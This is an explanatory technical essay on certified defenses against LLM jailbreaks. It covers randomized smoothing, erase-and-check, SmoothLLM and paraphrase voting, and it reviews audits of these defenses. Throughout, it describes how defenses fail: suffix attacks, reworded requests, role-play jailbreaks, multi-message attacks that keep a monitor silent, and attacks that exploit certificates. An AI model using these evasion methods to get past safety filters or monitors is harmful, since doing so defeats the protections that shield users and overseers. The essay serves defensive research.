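Current models remain vulnerable to altered pictures more generally. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) concludes this from an attack on only the vision encoder, the component that converts a picture into numbers for the language model. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes highly transferable attacks on frontier models without access to their internals. These results don't establish a current success rate for jailbreaks, because fooling a model about a picture is easier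 than getting useful forbidden content from it.

A contest in 2026 had to decide how to weigh changes to pictures against changes to text. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe how 54 teams tried to make driving models give wrong answers about traffic scenes. The teams could alter six camera images and add a suffix to each question. Each answer earned

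(100 − correctness) × image similarity × 0.99ⁿ

points, where n is the number of characters in the suffix. A suffix of 20 characters therefore cost an attack 18% of its score, and one of 100 characters cost 63%. With a different penalty, the contest would have favored different attacks, and nothing in the mathematics says how many characters are worth a given change in a picture.

Most of the leading teams concentrated on the images. The winners blurred parts of the images and spread written characters across them, without using a suffix. Another top team wrote short phrases into every camera view. Despite the similarity score, teams could still use language in their attacks by writing it into the images.

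## How certificates against token edits are built

A limit on token edits defines a set of messages around the original, though their meanings may differ. A defender can try to prove that a safety filter gives the same answer for every message in that set. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the largest number of edits for which it holds is the original message's certified radius.

Interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through a network layer by layer, gives very loose bounds on large networks. The main alternative, randomized smoothing, uses only the network's outputs on many altered copies of an input. Researchers first developed it for images.

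### Smoothing an image classifier

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any existing classifier f. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each and returns the most common answer. The noise changes each color value independently and follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) whose standard deviation σ the defender chooses.

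Suppose that there are only two classes and that f answers "horse" on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half. Then g answers "horse" for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 this number is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16. For p = 0.9 the radius is 0.64, and at p = 0.5 it shrinks to zero.

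The guarantee has to hold for the worst classifier that fits the evidence. When the attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The defender knows that f is wrong on 1% of the original cloud, but not where those errors are. In the worst case, they all lie on the side the attacker is moving toward, behind a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's center. The move brings the boundary closer by r/σ standard deviations, so the share of "horse" answers falls to Φ(2.33 − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That share stays above one half if r is less than 2.33σ.

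This argument assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the radius without knowing more about f than these shares, because the worst-case classifier fails just beyond it.

On ImageNet, 49% of pictures were certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. A radius of 1 allows the attacker to change one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Larger radii require more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%. The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a 224 × 224 pixel picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 194.

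Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If f outputs "horse" for all 1,000 sampled copies, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, but can't conclude that p is 1.

Defenders who want proofs for text similar to those for images have to erase, mask or replace whole tokens or characters, because words have no color values that can be adjusted slightly.

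### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

The simplest certificate for text comes from a procedure that Kumar and colleagues call erase-and-check, which uses no randomness. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it runs a safety filter on the full message, then on the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. It rejects the message if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

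The proof takes one line. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so erase-and-check rejects the message whenever the filter would have caught the original. Averaged over a collection of harmful requests, this gives

detection by erase-and-check, with any suffix of up to d tokens ≥ detection by the filter, with no suffix.

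An example from Chen and colleagues shows why it matters to try deletions of every length. A defense that always deleted the last two tokens would undo every two-token suffix, but if a customer added only one token to the film request, it would delete that token and the word "killer."

To certify the procedure, Kumar and colleagues only had to run their filters on harmful requests with no adversarial suffix. A filter made by prompting Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 requests. A filter based on DistilBERT, a much smaller model, which they trained for the task, detected all 120 requests in its test set. These are also the certified detection rates for any suffix of up to d tokens. The perfect score is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a filter with a true detection rate of 97.5% would score 120 out of 120 about 5% of the time. The DistilBERT filter's training examples also came from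 the same collection as its test requests.

Erasing tokens makes a large difference. When Kumar and colleagues used the DistilBERT filter without erasing, 12-token GCG suffixes reduced its detection rate to zero.

The guarantee does not cover safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody has a reason to make a safe prompt look harmful, so they measured accuracy on these prompts instead. When erasing up to 20 tokens, the procedure correctly labeled 97% of safe prompts with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

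The amount of computation a certificate requires depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. Suppose a customer adds six tokens to the 14-word film request, making 20 in total, and the defender wants a certificate that covers up to six added tokens.

| Where the six tokens may go | What the defender has to erase | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| at the end | the last 1 to 6 tokens | 7 |
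| in one block anywhere | every block of up to 6 tokens | 106 |
| scattered anywhere | every combination of up to 6 tokens | 60,460 |

To cover 20 added tokens, the defender would need 21 checks if the tokens were all at the end of the prompt and about 15 billion if they could be scattered through it. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, covering two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt and covering six took 28 seconds. Covering a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds.

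More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless message, seven checks would flag 0.7% of harmless messages, and 60,460 checks would flag practically all of them. The DistilBERT filter still labeled 99.2% of safe prompts correctly when it covered six scattered tokens, so its errors are clearly not independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained it on safe prompts with tokens missing. The Llama 2 filter had no such training, and they tested it on at most three scattered tokens.

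A defender can save time by checking only a random sample of the shortened versions, but this gives up the proof. Kumar and colleagues found that checking 30% of them still caught more than 90% of GCG attacks. The sample includes the exact original request only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have flagged versions with a few of the request's tokens missing or a few of the attack's tokens left over.

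Erase-and-check proves nothing about swaps. If a customer writes "movie" for "film," no amount of erasing brings the word "film" back.

### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to the chatbot itself. The defense makes N copies of a message and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, a judge decides which answers count as jailbreaks, and the defense returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

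The method relies on GCG suffixes being fragile. With some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate to below 1%. If each copy has a probability α of getting a safe answer, the probability that the whole system gives a safe answer is

the sum, for t from N/2 to N, of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, and N/2 is rounded up. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the result is 0.994. A five-to-five tie counts as safe because a jailbreak needs a strict majority. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is already more likely, so with α = 0.3 the probability of a safe answer drops to 0.15.

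To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable," meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Then α is the probability that the defense's random changes hit at least k of those characters. Suppose that k is 6, that a message has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and that the defense changes 24. On average, ten of the changes land in the suffix. The probability that at least six do is 0.978, which is α.

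Taken literally, the assumption is almost certainly false. It implies that any suffix of the same length that differs from a working one in k or more places must fail, but GCG can produce many different working suffixes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) propose a weaker assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. They measured how often attacks on Llama 2 still worked after random changes to the suffix and found a gradual decline, not a sudden drop to zero. For GCG with randomly replaced characters, they fitted the curve

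success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore call a suffix "(k, ε)-unstable" if the jailbreak still succeeds with a probability of at most ε once random changes have hit at least k of its characters. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) × (probability of hitting at least k characters).

According to their curve, six changes bring the success rate below 5%, so α in the example above is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for an organization that wants to stop 95% of attacks. By the formula, two copies would already stop 99.5%, and ten would stop 99.998%.

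Those percentages are too high, because ε is an average over many suffixes, while the formula requires a value that holds for each one. Suppose that after six changes, 95 of 100 suffixes always fail and the other five always work. The average success rate is 5%, but voting cannot stop those five, so the defense stops about 95% of attacks however many copies it makes.

A more basic difference between this guarantee and the one for erase-and-check is which suffixes they cover. Erase-and-check covers every request that the filter recognizes, followed by any tokens up to the limit, so nobody has to guess what kind of suffix the attacker will use. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only suffixes that stop working when a few characters change, and the attacker chooses the suffix. The line about a review for a local newspaper remains readable with a few wrong letters, so if it persuades the assistant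 at all, it will probably do so in most of the copies too. Erase-and-check with d = 20 covers that line because only its length matters.

Pratap and colleagues point out that conditions like these can at least be tested. Robey and colleagues tested their defense against GCG attacks adapted to it and report that it held up. But such tests cover only the attacks tried. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's version explicitly assumes an attacker who can't adjust the suffix in response to the altered copies.

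A few copies also provide little evidence about a new message. Pratap and colleagues note that, with a standard 95% confidence interval, it takes at least six copies to show that most altered copies would get the same verdict, even if all of them agree. With ten copies, at least nine have to agree.

### The worst filter that fits the evidence

Chen and colleagues apply the reasoning behind the image certificate to text without assuming anything about the attack. They certify a safety filter that labels many randomly altered copies of a message. One version masks each token with probability β, and another uses the same probability to replace each token with a random one. The system flags the message if the share of copies labeled harmful reaches a threshold.

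Suppose the filter labels as harmful a share p of the masked copies of the plain request, and an attacker then swaps d tokens. Chen and colleagues work out how far this share can fall by treating the question as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items with different weights and values. Each possible masked copy is an item. Its weight is its probability given the original message, and its value is its probability given the attacked one.

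In the worst case, the copies that the filter labels "harmful" have a total weight of p, as observed, but the lowest possible total value. The worst-case filter therefore labels the copies with the lowest ratio of value to weight first.

With masking, there are only two kinds of copies to consider. If the masks happen to hide all d swapped positions, the copy looks the same for both messages. The probability of this is β^d. Every other copy of the original shows at least one word that the attacker has removed, so it can't come from the attacked message and has a value of zero. The worst filter uses up as many of its labels as it can on these copies, whose total weight is 1 − β^d. The rest of its labels have to go on copies that both messages share, so

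share of harmful labels after the attack ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

With p = 0.99 and β = 0.9, six swaps leave a guaranteed share of 0.99 − (1 − 0.531) = 0.521, and seven leave 0.468. At a threshold of 0.5, the certificate therefore covers six swaps.

Real filters are unlikely to reach these numbers on short requests. If β is 0.9, a copy of the film request shows only 1.4 of its 14 words on average. In 81% of copies, the masks hide both "ends" and "killer," so the message no longer asks for the ending. A filter that flagged only copies that still asked for the ending would therefore flag at most 19%, not 99%.

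Chen and colleagues state this limit in terms of K, the number of tokens a request has to lose before it stops being harmful. If the filter doesn't flag copies without those tokens, p can be at most 1 − β^K. Putting this into the masking formula gives

guaranteed share after the attack ≤ β^d − β^K.

The right-hand side is positive only if d is smaller than K. For the film request, K is 2, and the guaranteed share after a single swap can't exceed 0.25 at any masking rate, so this method can't certify even one swap with a threshold of 0.5. Certifying one swap at that threshold would require K to be at least 5.

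A filter can get around the limit by guessing at the masked words. The average radius of 2.76 mentioned above comes from a setup in which GPT-4o fills in those words before the filter reads the text. GPT-4o apparently sometimes guessed a harmful request from the words that remained.

Replacing tokens at random gives stronger certificates than masking for the same p and β, because any altered copy could come from either message. The difference is small with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

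As with images, the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the filter's behavior than p.

### Certified radii for real filters

A threshold of 0.5 certifies nothing on these short requests, so Chen and colleagues use 0.000046. The system then flags a message if roughly one altered copy in 22,000 looks harmful. They chose this threshold by running the filter on 100,000 altered copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If the filter flags none of a prompt's copies, the true share it would flag for that prompt is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. They don't claim that other harmless prompts would never cause false alarms.

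The radius depends heavily on this choice. The table gives the average certified number of swaps anywhere in the message, for 50 harmful requests and filters based on three language models, with β = 0.1.

| Share of copies that must look harmful | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.01% | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
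| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

With masking at β = 0.1, even at the lowest threshold, certifying each extra swap requires the filter's miss rate to fall tenfold. A filter that misses 1% of the altered copies gets a radius of 1, one that misses 0.1% gets 2, and one that misses 0.01% gets 3.

For random replacement anywhere in the message, the average radius ranged from 1.02 for the Vicuna filter to 2.02 for the GPT-4o filter. The GPT-4o figure is close to 2.12, the estimated limit set by the requests' meaning, so a better proof could add very little on requests this short.

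Longer messages can allow larger certified radii. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times in the same message, the average certified radius for a Llama 3 filter rose from 1.06 to 6.62 (with β = 0.25). The limit set by meaning rose even more, from 2.12 to 14.60, because an attacker would have to remove the harmful words from all five copies. The certified radius rose less because random noise treats every token alike and often alters the words that matter.

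Chen and colleagues also report an average radius of 6.41 in a "suffix" setting. They leave the first ten tokens of the request unaltered, add a long stretch of padding at the end and apply random replacement to everything after the tenth token. The radius counts only swaps within that region, and the proof doesn't cover insertions or deletions, so the result doesn't mean that the filter withstands every six-token suffix.

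The film request shows why this radius is so much larger. Its first ten words, "Tell me how the film ends and who turns out," already ask for the ending, and they stay intact in every copy the filter receives. The radius grows to 11.47 at β = 0.5 and becomes infinite at β = 1, when nothing after the tenth token remains. At that point the filter would flag any message that began with those ten words, even one that continued "Do not answer this."

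Randomized defenses look much more robust in tests than their proofs guarantee. In tests with 20-token suffixes, SmoothLLM refused 62–68% of requests, and versions with masked or replaced tokens refused 80–88%, even though the attack was designed with full knowledge of each defense. Defenses without randomness refused at most 2%. Chen and colleagues themselves doubt the results of these tests.

The proofs can't establish how much of this robustness is real, because most of the certified radii are far below 20, and the randomness may only have kept the attacker from telling which changes helped. The two results also measure somewhat different things, since the attack tests count a chatbot's refusals, identified by a list of phrases, while the certificates apply to a safety filter's decisions.

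Past results for defenses without randomness are a reason to doubt the high numbers. With a filter that rejects odd-looking text, Vicuna refused 98% of requests when the attacker prepared the suffixes without access to the filter, but none when the attacker took the filter into account.

The proofs also take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used a million altered copies per request, and computing all their certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end AI chips. With 10,000 copies, the average radius for masking in the table above would fall from 1.64 to 1.39.

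### Larger claims in 2026

A newer proposal, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger radii for a method it calls "certified semantic smoothing." The method randomly masks tokens in the user's message, which the paper calls the semantic part, and always keeps the developer's instructions and the chat formatting, which the attacker can't change. The certificate still counts changed tokens and doesn't cover all messages with the same meaning. The paper describes the attacker as free to insert and delete tokens too, but the proof compares messages position by position, so it covers only swaps.

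If the user's message has N tokens and each copy keeps k of them, the chance that a copy contains none of R swapped tokens is

ρ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k).

This plays the same role as β^d in Chen and colleagues' formula. An attack can lower the leading answer's share by at most 1 − ρ and raise its rival's share by at most 1 − ρ, so the leading answer stays ahead if its lead is greater than 2(1 − ρ). With two possible answers, this condition is the same as Chen and colleagues' masking bound at a threshold of 0.5.

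Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and printed algorithm use a different one, which requires only a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ. That threshold is lower by exactly 1, which is the largest lead possible. Suppose each copy of the film request keeps seven of the 14 words and the attacker swaps one, so ρ is 0.5. The printed condition then certifies the result with any lead at all, even 51% to 49%, while the condition in the proof requires a lead greater than 1, which is impossible.

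The same is true whenever copies keep at least half of the tokens. The table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report for Llama 3 with the largest radius that the proof's condition could allow for any filter.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | Score on a general-knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
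| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |

Elsewhere Cheng and colleagues give an average radius of 14.6 for messages with 70% of the tokens kept. But with the 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence they describe, even the printed condition allows at most seven swaps. These radii should be disregarded unless they are corrected. A valid radius of six may be possible when copies keep only 10% of the tokens, but the model then loses half its score on the exam.

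The error doesn't affect their measured results. After they trained Llama 3 to recognize harmful requests from partial text, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The training may well be a useful defense, but this result is evidence about known attacks, not a proof.

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) extend SmoothLLM by having each altered copy rewritten as normal text before the chatbot answers it. Their theorem says that a vote over N copies refuses a harmful request with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the chance α of a refusal on each copy satisfies

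α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.89. This bound is presented as tight, but the exact formula for SmoothLLM's vote shows that about 0.70 is enough. The larger problem is that the theorem only describes how votes add up, so a defender can't use it to find α for an untried attack.

Lin and colleagues try to fill this gap by assuming that α rises at least in proportion to the amount of random change, and they call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast something can rise, so it can't guarantee that α rises at all.

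Their experiments are more useful because they compare how much several defenses interfere with ordinary work. The table shows how often four models followed explicit instructions in harmless requests.

| Model | No defense | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM | Lin and colleagues' best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 38.1% | 19.3% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| Llama 2 | 36.6% | 17.2% | 17.0% | 33.6% |
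| Qwen2.5 | 61.6% | 34.4% | 31.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 47.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% |

Erase-and-check does far worse here than on Kumar and colleagues' safe prompts, where its accuracy was 97–98%. The two tests used different prompts and possibly a different filter, so a defender would need to measure false alarms on real traffic before relying on either figure.

Lin and colleagues' method loses little partly because, when the vote favors answering, the chatbot replies to the original message rather than to a randomly altered copy. This keeps the alterations from affecting the replies honest users get, but it also means an attacker who wins the vote gets a reply to the attack exactly as written.

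## What the certificates say about a reworded request

Suppose the cinema buys an erase-and-check filter that erases up to 20 tokens from the end of a message. The seller advertises a certified detection rate of 92%, the figure Kumar and colleagues report for their Llama 2 filter.

That number applies to one list of requests. The filter alone detects 92% of them, and the certificate guarantees that no suffix of up to 20 tokens can lower the full system's detection rate on that list below 92%.

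### The film request with a suffix and in other words

A customer sends "Tell me how the film ends and who turns out to be the killer," followed by 20 meaningless tokens. Erasing all 20 leaves only the request, so the system rejects the message if the bare filter recognizes that request.

A second customer sends "Write the diary entry in which the detective names the person she has arrested." The system checks this too, then the same sentence without "arrested," then without "has arrested," and so on until no words are left. None of these versions is the plain request. Deleting words from the middle wouldn't produce it either, because the two requests share only the word "the."

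The system will therefore reject the second message only if the bare filter flags the diary request, or some fragment of it, as a request for the ending. If the filter doesn't, the theorem is still true but gives the cinema no protection against that request. Erase-and-check extends protection to suffixes of up to 20 tokens on requests the filter already flags, but it doesn't help the filter detect a new wording. The advertised 92% doesn't apply to the diary request because that request isn't on the list.

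### A list of blunt requests

The list is AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. Most are short commands that openly name the wrongdoing, such as a request for a video tutorial on fraud. The requests average 16 tokens, and the longest has 33. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues had ChatGPT write 520 safe prompts on topics such as Halloween folklore and the life of Marie Curie.

A filter could probably tell these two lists apart by vocabulary alone. They contain few hard cases, such as a harmful request in innocent words or an innocent question in alarming words ("Is the killer in this film too frightening for a ten-year-old?"). A perfect score on them is therefore weak evidence that a filter would recognize the diary request.

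The instructions for the Llama 2 filter may make it worse at catching reworded requests. They tell the model to answer "not harmful" if a request is unclear or incomplete. This makes sense for erase-and-check, which produces many sentence fragments and would otherwise raise many false alarms. But people who reword a forbidden request are often trying to make its purpose unclear, so the same instruction could let their requests through. As future work, Kumar and colleagues list certificates that allow changes to the harmful request itself.

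### An audit with public jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defenses against reworded requests. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord, and added some of their own. Most use role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. The researchers ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, producing 13,800 records across all settings of the defenses. They used Llama Guard to classify the answers, and people checked a sample of its labels.

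For each defense, they first wrote down the assumption it relies on and the pattern they expected if reworded attacks violated that assumption. They tested SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, perplexity filtering, a method that masks 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in, and a method that votes over paraphrases. The table shows attack success rates for single messages.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Mask and refill | Paraphrase voting | Perplexity filter |
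|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 11.5% |

Most of the safety in this table comes from the models rather than the defenses. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, and no defense changed the average by more than 2.7 points. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, within this test, choosing a better model matters more than choosing a better defense. But the averages in effect describe only Phi-4 and Granite, since a defense can't improve on a model that already refuses everything.

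For erase-and-check, the success rate was 13.16% whether the defense erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this pattern for attacks with no removable suffix. Erasing half a prompt removed 198 tokens on average, so the prompts must have averaged about 400 tokens, roughly 25 times the length of an AdvBench request.

However, a filter that detected nothing would produce the same flat line, and the audit has no suffix attacks for comparison. Some of the audit's figures also seem inconsistent with the original procedure. It reports 91 missed jailbreaks among prompts for which every shortened version was "unsafe," but erase-and-check should reject a prompt if even one version is unsafe. Either the label refers to something other than the filter's decision or the audit used a different rule.

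The table is also noisy. Erase-and-check can only block a message or let it through unchanged, so it can't make DeepSeek-R1 answer 11 prompts that it would otherwise refuse. Those successes probably reflect random variation between runs or some difference in the setup. I would therefore be careful with the most striking result, Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. It is one of 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct its p-value (about 0.03) for testing so many. They attribute the rise to the defense and suggest that random typos disturb the wording that Phi-4 has learned to refuse, which is plausible.

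The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, which included 346 successful jailbreaks. The records cover only 100 different prompts, each counted once for every combination of six models and five thresholds, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be. The result is still unsurprising, because such a filter is designed to let fluent English through.

### A monitor that stays silent

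Pratap and colleagues also tested attacks that spread a request over four messages, with a monitor reading the conversation after each one. The monitor gives message i a score ℓᵢ, which is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary use. It keeps a running total,

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ),

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and a customer's four questions about the film score −0.5, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. The total goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, and the monitor stays silent.

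This rule is also guaranteed to have essentially the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change among rules with the same rate of false alarms. The guarantee assumes that scores average below zero in ordinary conversations and above zero once an attack begins. A customer who asks four innocent-looking questions violates that assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover the attack, much as the erase-and-check certificate doesn't cover the diary request.

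Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised no alert in 87.9% of those. A model's resistance to single-message attacks was a poor predictor of its resistance in these conversations. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message attack, was jailbroken 75.7% of the time, while OLMo 3.1 was jailbroken 5% of the time. There was no run without the monitor, so the audit can't show whether monitoring prevented any jailbreaks.

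The monitor also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the remaining conversations. Pratap and colleagues call these false positives, but the conversations seem to have been failed attacks, and flagging those is hardly a mistake. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how often honest customers would trigger the monitor.

The 87.9% may be unfair to the monitor's inventors, who reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. They hadn't specified how to add up evidence across messages, so the auditors chose to use a running total. The published figure also pools all the conversations, half of which were scored only by keywords. But the audit was lenient in one respect, because the attackers didn't know which defense they faced and didn't try to adapt.

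### Certificates for altered pictures

In vision, a picture altered beyond the certified radius can itself receive a certificate for the wrong label. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered pictures with smooth patterns of light and shade. The changes were large in ℓ2 but looked natural, because they penalized abrupt changes and shifts in color. They also searched for pictures whose noisy copies would nearly all get the same wrong label, since randomized smoothing gives a larger radius when more of the copies agree.

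The table compares the average certified radius of ordinary pictures with that of the altered, mislabeled ones.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

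On CIFAR-10, a defender who trusted pictures with larger certified radii would have trusted the altered pictures more than the ordinary ones. The attack did less well on ImageNet with more noise, but there Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels. They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks certified by a version of interval bound propagation. For the larger networks at a radius of 8/255, about 29% of ordinary pictures were certified with the right label, and about 33% of altered pictures were certified with a wrong one.

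These certificates are all true. In one example, a smoothed classifier labels an altered picture of a black swan "hook." Its certificate correctly guarantees that every picture within a small distance of the altered one also gets the label "hook." The defender has only the altered picture, so the proof can't depend on how much someone changed it or what it originally showed.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) stress in *Et Tu Certifications* that certificates in general don't show that a label is correct. A certified radius is the distance within which the label can't change, and an attacked picture with a stable wrong label has one too. In research papers the radius does measure safety, because the researchers know the correct labels and count only correctly classified pictures. A company uses the classifier because it doesn't know the correct labels, so it can't exclude the misclassified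 pictures.

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case: a hypothetical classifier that answers "horse" for three quarters of the noisy copies of any picture. With σ = 0.5, every picture gets a certified radius of about 0.34, but the classifier is right about only one CIFAR-10 picture in ten.

Something similar could happen with text. If a filter classifies the diary request and nearly all of its altered copies as safe, a smoothing method that can certify both safe and harmful verdicts will certify the request as safe. Erase-and-check avoids this problem because its guarantee covers only harmful requests. It never certifies that a message is safe, so the cinema shouldn't treat an accepted message as proven safe.

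Certificates can even help attackers. Cullen and colleagues built an attack that uses the certified radius at each step. Since no picture within that radius gets a wrong label, the attack can jump past it. Once it finds a mislabeled picture, it uses that picture's radius to move back toward the original without losing the wrong label. The attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret. For erase-and-check, the equivalent secret is the maximum number of tokens erased, since an attacker who knows the limit is 20 can add 21.

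*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) tested a certified ImageNet classifier against attacks not limited to any radius. The attacks used an image generator to alter either the fine detail of a picture or its overall style. The classifier's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 37.8% when the detail was altered and to 21.7% when the style was altered. In a separate check of 4,800 such pictures, the majority of three raters agreed with the intended label 99.2% of the time.

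*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certificates are not a distraction, because resistance to norm-bounded attacks is a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses and proofs end the cycle of defenses being proposed and then broken. I think both sides are right about different claims. The swan certificate proves that the label stays the same for pictures near the altered one, but it isn't evidence that the label is correct.

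### Voting over paraphrases

An obvious repair is to reword the copies of the message instead of changing their characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to produce several versions of each message through seven kinds of rewriting, including paraphrase, summary, translation and spelling correction. The chatbot answers every version, and the answers go to a vote, as in SmoothLLM. A small network selects the kinds of rewriting, and tends to pick summaries for attacks and spelling correction for harmless messages.

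Suppose a customer wraps the film request in a long story about a dying novelist who needs to hear the ending. A summary may drop the story and leave "Explain how the film ends," which the assistant refuses. Rewording is less likely to work on the diary request, because a faithful paraphrase, such as "Write the detective's journal entry naming the arrested person," still asks for the ending indirectly.

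Ji and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on 50 harmful requests. For the first, they prepared attacks against the undefended chatbot and then tried them on the defended one. For the second, they attacked the defended chatbot directly. The table gives success rates, with erase-and-check for comparison.

| Model and attack | Prepared without the defense: none / erase-and-check / paraphrase voting | Aimed at the defense: none / erase-and-check / paraphrase voting |
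|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, PAIR | 100% / 10% / 20% | 76% / 28% / 34% |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN | 100% / 2% / 26% | 90% / 60% / 42% |
| Llama 2, PAIR | 86% / 0% / 24% | 16% / 0% / 2% |
| Llama 2, AutoDAN | 76% / 0% / 0% | 36% / 24% / 18% |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 92% / 12% / 28% | 52% / 12% / 20% |

On Vicuna, paraphrase voting stopped about three quarters of the attacks prepared without the defense in mind, but only a little over half of those designed to beat it. The defense is useful, but not reliable against a determined attacker.

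Erase-and-check did surprisingly well against PAIR, even though its theorem doesn't cover PAIR's rewritten requests. The filter must have detected many of them by itself. The PAIR prompt that Ji and colleagues print puts a fictional story around an explicit request for help with a named crime, which even a simple filter might detect. The audit found no such benefit, perhaps partly because its prompts were much longer and their writers had often hidden the request more carefully.

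Erase-and-check reduced the share of harmless instructions that Vicuna followed correctly from 46.8% to 22.9%, while paraphrase voting reduced it only to 44.2%. Paraphrase voting had a larger effect on Llama 2, where it reduced the same score from 44.7% to 31.1%.

### Can a proof cover every text with the same meaning?

Ji and colleagues offer no certificate, and the mathematics of smoothing shows what one would require. Suppose the filter labels a share p of a message's copies harmful. For any method of making copies,

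share of harmful labels after the attack ≥ p − δ,

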